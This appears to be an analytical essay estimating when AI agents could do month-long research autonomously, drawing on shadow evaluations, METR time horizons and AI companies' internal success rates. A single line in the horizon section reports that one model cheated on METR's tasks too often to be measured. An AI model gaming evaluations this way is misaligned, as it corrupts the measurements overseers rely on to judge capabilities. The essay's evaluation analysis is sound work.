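Research is harder to grade than code, because no test suite exists for a new idea. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and cited the acceptances as evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* explains why this is weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

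Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote that paper, used a method they call shadow evaluation:

1. The authors of an unpublished paper write down its central research question, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper. It can't look up the answer, because the answer isn't online.
3. The original authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

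They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables changes in character. In each case, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

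The agents did nearly all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was a bug in the scaffolding. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

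| | Persona paper | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evidence | Hand-picked traits, and a small training set with little justification | A few hand-designed signals |
| Main fault in the reasoning | A possibly circular measure, and choices that seemed to follow the results | A few failed signals taken as proof that no such signal works |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Writing | Dense and heavily hedged | Full of irrelevant engineering details |

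The agents made the decisive mistakes early. Both authors said they had started with hypotheses similar to the agents' first ones. But the agents tested theirs on small datasets, got negative results and moved on. A good researcher would have asked whether such small experiments could have detected the effect at all. Within ten hours, both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims. The agent on the persona question had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

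Criticism from AI reviewers did not fix the papers. The reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents ran some of the further experiments the reviewers asked for, but when a review attacked the basis of the work, they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until the paper was accurate but of little interest.

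### What two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of two failures in a row is (1 − p)², which stays above 5% until p reaches about 78%, so an agent that succeeds most of the time could still fail twice. To rule out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need to see 29 projects all fail.

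Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers scored both papers far below acceptance and found similar faults in them. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffolding and saw nearly all the same failures. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, which may have made them harsher.

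A bigger problem for the inability argument is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on them, and a new hire might also have produced a rejected paper in a week. The new hire would also have had some supervision. Half an hour with a senior colleague on the second day might have stopped an agent from giving up its best idea, but the agents had no such meeting. The test was stricter about both time and supervision than the standard for autonomous junior-researcher work.

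These tasks also take people months, so their length could explain the failures as well as poor judgement could. Two observations suggest that judgement is the better explanation. The same model, Opus 4.8, roughly matched the best experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, which had a clear score. The agents also went wrong within hours, while their engineering remained sound for six days. If length were the main problem, the engineering should have deteriorated too.

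### METR's judgement tests

Testing judgement on short tasks would separate the two explanations more cleanly. Kinniment and colleagues included judgement-heavy tasks in their November report, and Newsroom America describes two of them, based on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

In one task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar exercise in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks (METR, 2026). One of them, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, is based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Reading and rating an argument takes a person minutes, or perhaps an hour. If a model that can complete day-long programming tasks does this worse than people, the length of the task can't be the reason. In such a test, human opinion is the standard of correctness, so a model may lose points for an unusual view that is right.

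In the other task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. This is real research work with no quick check, because people can tell whether a design is useful only after someone has built the evaluation and learned something from it. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

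Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design could be competent enough for a colleague to discuss and still not be worth building. But Newsroom America's account doesn't define the bar, so it supports neither the stronger claim that models can't design evaluations nor the claim that they now can. Using the result to argue that models lack this ability would require METR's grading scale and the number of designs. It would also help to know how the same graders rate designs by METR's own staff, since most first drafts by people may not be useful either.

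### A separate barrier or a delay

One reading of this evidence is that judgement is a separate barrier, which longer time horizons will not remove. The best argument for this reading comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training reinforces whatever scored well, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because the result arrives late and is open to dispute. The training that lengthens time horizons might therefore add little judgement.

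The measurements are consistent with slower AI progress on tasks that are hard to check. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not extend to such tasks. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that its index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. In the SWE-bench study, maintainers' assessments of the changes also seemed to improve more slowly than the automatic scores, though METR considers this finding weaker than the study's main result.

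On the other reading, judgement lags other abilities by some months but improves along with them. Models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. Choosing experiments is also a form of judgement, and on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks the models went from far behind the experts to ahead of them. Those tasks gave quick feedback, though, so the result is only partly relevant here.

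Developers might be able to train judgement directly using AI reviews like those in the shadow evaluations. If a model can reliably recognise bad research, its verdict can serve as the score for reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewers a mix of good and bad unpublished papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

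*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November post, says that the company's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at picking promising directions. One pretraining researcher doubted that this advantage would last long.

The two readings predict the same results for today's models but different results for later ones, so a single round of tests can't show which is right. The table uses invented horizons to show what to look for. It assumes that the horizon on clearly scored tasks doubles every four months, and that the horizon on judgement tasks starts at a quarter of that length.

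| Months from now | Clearly scored tasks | Judgement tasks, eight months behind | Judgement tasks, doubling once a year | Judgement tasks, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 8 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

The ratio between the two horizons stays at four if judgement only lags, but keeps growing if judgement is a separate barrier, reaching 16 or 32 after a year. METR's horizons for the strongest models are uncertain by more than a factor of two, so it would probably take three or four generations of models to see the difference. The same people would have to grade the judgement tasks each time, without knowing which model had done the work. If longer judgement tasks turn out to be no harder than short ones, a horizon makes no sense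 for them, and testers should track the success rate on a fixed set of tasks instead.

Experiments on a single model could produce an answer sooner. A tester could take problems like Jaffe and Sherburn's and hide the scores from both the agents and the experts until the end. If the agents lost their lead, that would mean they depend on quick feedback more than people do. A tester could also repeat the shadow evaluations, adding half an hour of a senior researcher's advice on the second day. If the agents then produced acceptable papers, their missing judgement would not keep them from junior-researcher work, because a new hire gets that much help anyway. If they still failed after good advice, the barrier reading would be much stronger. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, which will at least show whether the rejections continue.

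For now, a developer should assume that models' judgement is delayed rather than permanently limited. The one direct comparison over time, METR's grading of evaluation designs, supports this, though it covers a single kind of task. Wrongly expecting a delay is also the less harmful mistake. It leads a developer to retest its models more often than necessary, while wrongly expecting a permanent limit may lead it to keep relying on a safety argument that is no longer true.

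## Checking the limit against research work inside AI companies

AI companies have a large record of agents doing real research work, because their researchers use agents all day and the software logs what happens. The logs contain much of what test designers leave out, such as vague requests, old code that only one colleague understands, and goals that change halfway through. But nobody has timed a person on the same work, and often nobody wrote down in advance what would count as success.

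### Turning agent sessions into success rates

To measure task length on its own work, a company samples agent sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a skilled person, judges whether the agent succeeded, and counts how often someone stepped in. It then groups the tasks by estimated length and calculates a success rate for each group, though each step can bias the result. OpenAI judges success with an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts the sessions.

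The sample contains only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers don't give an agent tasks they expect it to fail, so the measured success rate is too high for research work in general. Long projects also tend to be missing from the log, because a three-week project run through forty sessions is recorded as forty short tasks. OpenAI's September chart of success over time left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which reduces noise but is likely to remove the longest tasks first.

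Running agents in parallel can make them look worse than they are. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). If four agents attempt the same repair and the researcher keeps one result, the log may show three failures even though the repair was completed.

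The human times are estimates, usually made by a model. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes an OpenAI report on Codex users. About a quarter of the sampled users had delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure measures only what people asked for, not whether the agent completed it.

Even random errors in the estimates of task length make success appear to fall less steeply with length than it does. Some tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group will really take one hour, and some in the half-hour group will take three, so long tasks look easier than they are and short ones harder. Other errors could make the fall look too steep. For example, if an agent struggles for hours with a short task, a classifier may label the task as long. Some tasks also have no obvious length. Watching a training run overnight might keep a person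 on call for eight hours but need only twenty minutes of attention.

Judging success is hard because many sessions end without a clear outcome, and OpenAI excludes those from its success rate. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 65%. If researchers usually say so when something works and give up without comment when it doesn't, the true rate is near the bottom of that range.

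Human help is difficult to measure by counting interventions, because an intervention may be a correction that saved the work or a one-word reply telling the agent to carry on. The count also misses the help people give before the session starts, when they choose a problem of the right size and explain it well.

### OpenAI's figures

In September, OpenAI published data showing that success rates generally rose at several task lengths from January to July. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

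In November, OpenAI instead reported how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, this rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison. The March and October rates can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the rates published in September.

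These four numbers are enough to estimate a rough time horizon with METR's logistic formula. The calculation below assumes that every task in a group has the same length, the group's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer. Fitting each month separately gives a slope (β) of 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The table also shows the horizons if both months share the average slope, 0.58.

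| | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Shared slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is the most reliable of these, because it falls within the 2-to-4-hour group and hardly changes with the slope. It is a small fraction of the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. The 80% horizons are much less certain, since both groups have success rates far below 80%.

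The tasks in OpenAI's longest group take at most 8 hours, so these data don't cover junior-researcher work (40 to 167 hours), or even the tasks of "a few days" in OpenAI's definition of its research intern. If the October curves held for much longer tasks, an agent would complete a 120-hour project without help about 4 to 7% of the time, compared with 12 to 31% under the benchmark curves in the earlier worked example. Company data therefore appear to strengthen the inability argument, though the prediction is for tasks about 21 times as long as those in the longest group.

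However, success without any help is a stricter standard than a new hire has to meet. Half an hour of a senior colleague's time each week is six minutes per working day, which is enough for a correction or two. If half of October's successes on 4-to-8-hour tasks had needed help, as more than half did earlier in the year, agents would have completed 70% of those tasks in total. The actual proportion needing help had probably fallen by then, and OpenAI had changed its method. The relevant rate for junior-researcher work is between the unaided rate and the total, which may be far apart.

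### Differences between kinds of work

OpenAI also broke down unaided success rates by type of work. The monitoring and inference-code rates cover August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes. The table also includes rates from TechRadar for broad categories, and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* for technical questions and building environments.

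| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models | 25% |

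A research project needs several of these. Suppose an agent has to build one environment, launch one run, monitor it, analyse the results and write them up. If its chances at each step were independent, it would finish everything without help about 3% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58 × 0.69). The real figure could be higher, because an agent that succeeds at one part of a project is more likely to succeed at the rest, or lower, because most projects need more than one environment and one run. An agent that does very well at monitoring could still be unable to complete a project on its own.

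The rise since March is also harder to interpret because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If every task were either monitoring or inference code, moving 43% of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise average success by 23 percentage points, as much as the whole rise on 2-to-4-hour tasks, even if the agents had not improved.

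There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. In its September post, OpenAI classified the text its agents produced and found notable increases between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, which have the two highest success rates in the table. But every kind of work grew, and OpenAI measured the amount of text, not the number of tasks. A shift of 43% seems too large to have happened in seven months, so the agents probably improved as well. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing success rates by task length within each kind of work, or by applying March's mix of tasks to October's success rates.

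### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude handles at each level of autonomy. Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Rundown AI defines leading a task as completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Infobae reports that none of the tasks Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, the level above leading.

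Leading resembles the work of a supervised new hire more than OpenAI's measure does, because it starts from a broad prompt and allows some oversight. But the index gives no task lengths. It weights tasks by human working time and combines them into a single percentage. If a team's work consisted of ten one-hour tasks and one thirty-hour task, and Claude led only the one-hour tasks, the index would show 25%, even though Claude had led nothing that took a person more than an hour.

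The size of the rise may also be misleading. If Claude was already doing nearly half the work on many tasks in February, a modest improvement over the next few months would mean it did "most" of the work on all of them.

Claude also provided some of the ratings. A model might overrate its own contribution or miss a correction that a researcher made in conversation. If Anthropic used a newer version of Claude to rate the August work, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample from each month without telling them the month.

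Anthropic's 26% measures how much of the company's work Claude leads, including work that nobody delegated. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% or 35%, which measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers delegate to them. A company could have a high rate on one measure and a low one on the other. Someone arguing that AI is unable to do autonomous research work can cite Anthropic's report that no measured task was fully autonomous, but would also need to state how long the tasks were and how much supervision people gave.

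### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart of success by task length on its internal work. The chart is much like OpenAI's but covers a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares the Google and OpenAI data with the best-known benchmark trends. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

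Naam estimates benchmark horizons for models that METR never measured by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for a model's ability. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five additional points on the index. This rule gives estimates of about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the companies' internal figures.

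Naam concludes that the benchmark charts may be right about benchmarks but are badly misleading about real work, including work to improve AI. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. The gap is larger still for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Naam calculates that its original forecast of task lengths was more than 100 times too high. However, AI 2027 had warned that benchmark and real task lengths might differ a great deal, and its forecasts have since been revised.

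Sixteen minutes is 150 times shorter than the shortest junior-researcher project, so if Naam is right, his figures seem to strongly support an inability argument. But several things besides the agents' abilities contribute to the gap.

The benchmark estimates behind the 33-fold gap are extrapolations. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3.1 to 4 hours is only 12 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison understates the gap, since Mythos is older than the models OpenAI's researchers used in October, but it shows that more than half of the 33-fold gap depends on a rule of thumb still holding for newer models.

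Whose time is being estimated could explain more of the gap. METR's baseline workers come to each task without context, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. Naam acknowledges this factor and replies, correctly, that the gaps are larger than tenfold. However, the correction applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimates an insider's time, and OpenAI describes the estimate as the time "a human" would take. If that human is a capable outsider, the classifier's hours are already comparable to METR's and the gap remains as large as Naam says. OpenAI could check whether the estimates match insiders' times by asking researchers how long they would have needed for a few hundred of the sampled tasks.

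Ambiguous requests lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten is too unclear for anyone to complete, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table starts from OpenAI's October rates, assumes that a certain share of requests is impossible at every length, and refits the curve to the rest.

| Share of requests nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
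|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Naam has already allowed for this, and he says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The table supports him on the size of the gap, because even 44 minutes is far below the 9 hours that the benchmark rule suggests. But a researcher's job includes asking what a vague request means, and an agent that guesses wrongly where a good junior colleague would ask has failed at that part of the job. Removing all ambiguous requests from the data would therefore make agents look better than they are.

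OpenAI's unaided rate also depends on when researchers choose to step in. In a METR test, the agent works until it finishes or runs out of budget, but a researcher at OpenAI may step in after five minutes because the agent is slow or because they have just remembered a detail. If OpenAI counts this as an intervention, the task is not an unaided success, even if the agent would have succeeded without help. That would lower the unaided rate especially on short tasks, where stepping in takes almost no effort.

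### Whether the gap is growing

Naam recognises that a gap of constant size would do little to support his case. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, agents at OpenAI would reach today's benchmark level on real work in about 20 months. His case therefore depends on the claim that performance on real work is falling further behind performance on the benchmark.

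Naam bases that claim on the 80% horizon, and the result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the calculation with separate slopes, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose by only 30% from March to October, while its 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. A benchmark horizon that doubled every four months would have grown 3.4-fold over the same period, so the gap at 50% would have widened by about a quarter, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. With a shared slope, both of OpenAI's horizons grew about fourfold, and the gap shrank slightly.

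Naam had success rates for several task lengths, so his finding of slow growth in the 80% horizon has a better basis than a curve drawn through two points. The disagreement is over what it means. Some failures in real work have causes that better models won't fix, such as impossible requests, broken tools and impatient colleagues. If these end 15% of sessions, the agent needs to succeed in 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the measured 80% horizon stays short even while the agent makes fast progress on longer tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, so his result depends on whether the adjustment is large enough.

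Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. Suppose that in spring, agents complete 60% of routine two-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and researchers give them 80 routine tasks and 20 difficult ones. The agents complete 50 of the 100. By autumn, they can complete 75% of the routine tasks and 30% of the difficult ones, and researchers trust them with 40 routine tasks and 60 difficult ones. They now complete 48 of the 100, so the measured success rate has fallen even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

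Researchers might also have delegated more easy tasks, as the growth in monitoring suggests, which would make the measured improvement too large. Nobody can tell which effect was stronger without a fixed set of tasks. A company could build one by saving a few hundred real requests, with the code as it stood at the time, and giving the same set to each new model.

Naam is probably right that agents manage much shorter tasks in a company's daily work than on METR's benchmark. He gives good reasons not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project an agent can handle unsupervised. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, since it covers only a few months and depends on the 80% threshold.

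An 80% success rate is also the wrong threshold for arguing that agents lack an ability. Agents at OpenAI complete 80% of 16-minute tasks, but they also complete 35% of tasks that take 4 to 8 hours. A developer who quoted only the first figure would give a very misleading impression of what the agents can do.

### Replies and rival readings

The commentator Richard Hanania cited Naam in reply to a critic who argued that the exponential growth on METR's chart and similar measures pointed to very short timelines. Hanania took Naam's chart as a sign that such graphs can mislead, but he added no evidence about agents' work inside companies.

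*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* poses a more substantial challenge to Naam's broader conclusion, though it isn't a reply to him. It disputes the picture in which AI takes on longer and longer tasks alone until it can do whole research projects. For now, it argues, the better way to speed up research is to combine people and AI so that each does what it is good at and the researcher gets feedback sooner. On this view, a low success rate for AI working alone is weak evidence about how fast research is going.

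OpenAI's survey results fit this argument. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Agents fail at more than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks they attempt alone, but a researcher who spots a failure quickly can try again with little time lost, and each success saves hours. These preferences are weak evidence of speed, though, because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

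Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Naam's. He relies on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam had argued in September that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He mentions METR's finding in his November essay.

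The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can work twice as fast even while its agents, working alone, still fail at most tasks that take a few hours.

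## Projecting the growth in task length to multi-week projects

An inability argument based on task length holds only for a limited time, because agents manage longer tasks every few months. A developer who shows that its model fails at three-week projects today needs to know roughly when a successor will succeed at them. Projecting that date requires a current horizon, a doubling time and a target. The target here is 167 hours, or one working month, the top of the junior-researcher range.

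### Measured horizons since GPT-4

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for leading models. Most values come from METR's January 2026 release and predate the March correction, so the recent ones are somewhat too high. Lee gives the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The last row reflects the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The calculations below treat this rounded press figure as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

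| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | TH1.1 |
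| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4–6.9 hours | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | – | TH2 |

The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated too often for METR to trust any estimate.

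Horizons from different suites are not directly comparable. On METR's older suite, TH1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5. It ranks below GPT-5 in the table only because its figure there comes from TH1, while GPT-5's comes from a newer suite. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Astra also come from different suites, so the new tasks may account for some of the rise between them.

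Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This gives some support to the estimate of about 40 hours but doesn't independently confirm it, because converting such an index into hours requires the horizons that METR measured for earlier models.

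### Doubling times and the periods they cover

METR's original trend, from GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025, had a doubling time of about 7 months. The January 2026 release gave shorter doubling times for recent years:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 values for the models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
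| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for the November update. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they doubled every 7 months.

The starting date explains much of the difference between these figures. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew by half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled six times, or about once every three months. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of the slow period. Neither choice is wrong, but projecting from the 89-day figure assumes that growth won't slow like that again.

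The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For models released from 2023 onwards, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its task suite. The two calculations use mostly the same models, so this drop doesn't mean that AI progress sped up. For the same reason, the rise from 89 days in January to about 110 in November isn't evidence of a slowdown.

The horizon table allows a rough check on the 3.6-month doubling time. The horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 40 hours for Astra in September 2026. That is 3.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. The change of task suite could have distorted this estimate. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, and a shift of that size in either direction would put the doubling time between 3.1 and 4.5 months. So 3.6 months is plausible, and 7 months looks too slow for the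 past year.

Most of the evidence for steady doubling also comes from short tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. The projection assumes the same pace continues for tasks about twenty times longer.

### From the current horizon to a working month

The time until a horizon reaches a target is:

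months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month of 167 hours is about 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week, or 2.1 doublings. That growth would take about 7 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 14 months with a doubling time of 7 months. Counting from Astra's release in early September 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in April 2027 at the faster pace and in November 2027 at the slower one. It would reach a three-week project of 120 hours, which needs only 1.6 doublings, in February 2027 at the faster pace.

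The starting point is much lower for real company work. The success rates that OpenAI reported for October imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, or 3 hours if one request in ten was impossible to complete. Growing from 3 hours to 167 takes 5.8 doublings, or 21 months at the faster pace and 41 months at the slower.

The same calculation works for an 80% horizon, but the starting point for METR's tasks is less certain. For Astra, the table uses an assumed 80% horizon of 8 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, because Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was between four and five times its 80% horizon. For company work, the table uses the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October figures.

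| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks, 50%: 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| METR tasks, 80%: 8 hours | 4.4 | 16 months (December 2027) | 31 months (March 2029) |
| Company tasks, 50%: 3 hours | 5.8 | 21 months (July 2028) | 41 months (March 2030) |
| Company tasks, 80%: 16 minutes | 9.3 | 33 months (July 2029) | 65 months (March 2032) |

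The dates run from spring 2027 to spring 2032, and the starting point accounts for more of that range than the doubling time does. For predicting when agents will do month-long research projects, finding out which row describes research is therefore more useful than refining the slope of METR's chart.

If the current horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date in every row moves by one doubling time, which is half the projection in the top row. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was 5.5 times its estimate. If Astra's interval were that wide, its upper end would be 220 hours, and the data could not rule out a horizon already longer than a working month. TH2 has longer tasks, so its interval should be narrower. In the bottom rows the doubling time matters more, because any error in it is multiplied by six or nine.

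The 80% rows also depend on the 50% and 80% horizons growing at similar rates. METR expects this because their past trends have been very similar. However, METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 put its 50% horizon at almost 11 times its 80% horizon. A commenter on *METR time horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, called this gap a big trend break. If Astra had the same ratio, its 80% horizon would be under 4 hours, and the projection for METR's tasks at the faster pace would lengthen from 16 months to 20.

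OpenAI's own data are even less settled. Its 80% horizon either quadrupled or rose by about 30% between March and October, depending on the curve fit. If it quadrupled, it doubled every three and a half months, and the fast column is about right. If it rose by 30% in those seven months, the doubling time is about 18 months, and 9.3 doublings would take 14 years. Neither number is reliable enough for planning until the company publishes a longer series.

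An inability argument would fail before the 50% dates, because a developer can't say that a model is unable to do month-long projects if it completes one in five. On the logistic curve with the slope from the earlier worked example, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours already completes about 23% of 167-hour tasks. On METR's kind of task, then, models would already have passed a 20% limit by the time Astra came out. On company tasks, a model with a 50% horizon of 3 hours has a 20% horizon of about 16 hours, if the slope is the average of OpenAI's two months. That is 3.4 doublings short of 167 hours, which would take 12 months at the faster pace and 24 at the slower. Models would then pass the 20% limit on company tasks between October 2027 and October 2028, well before the 50% dates for the same work.

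### What could make horizons grow faster

The clearest reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps with the research that lengthens the tasks it can complete. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had access to test scores for three internal models stronger than any public one. METR estimates that progress there had doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Infobae reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less sure of the 80%.

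Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

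The finding still changed the views of informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi.

AI-assisted research produced the models behind the 3.6-month doubling time, so halving that figure because of METR's finding would count much of the same help twice. Only further acceleration would shorten the doubling time. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the conclusion.

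Horizons might also lengthen more easily once an agent has the general skills for long work. Four-day and four-week projects both require keeping records, noticing mistakes and changing the plan, so an agent that does these things reliably for four days may need little more training to do them for four weeks. But some problems appear only in long projects, such as realising in the third week that the original question was the wrong one. An agent that has never faced such problems may need to learn separately how to handle them.

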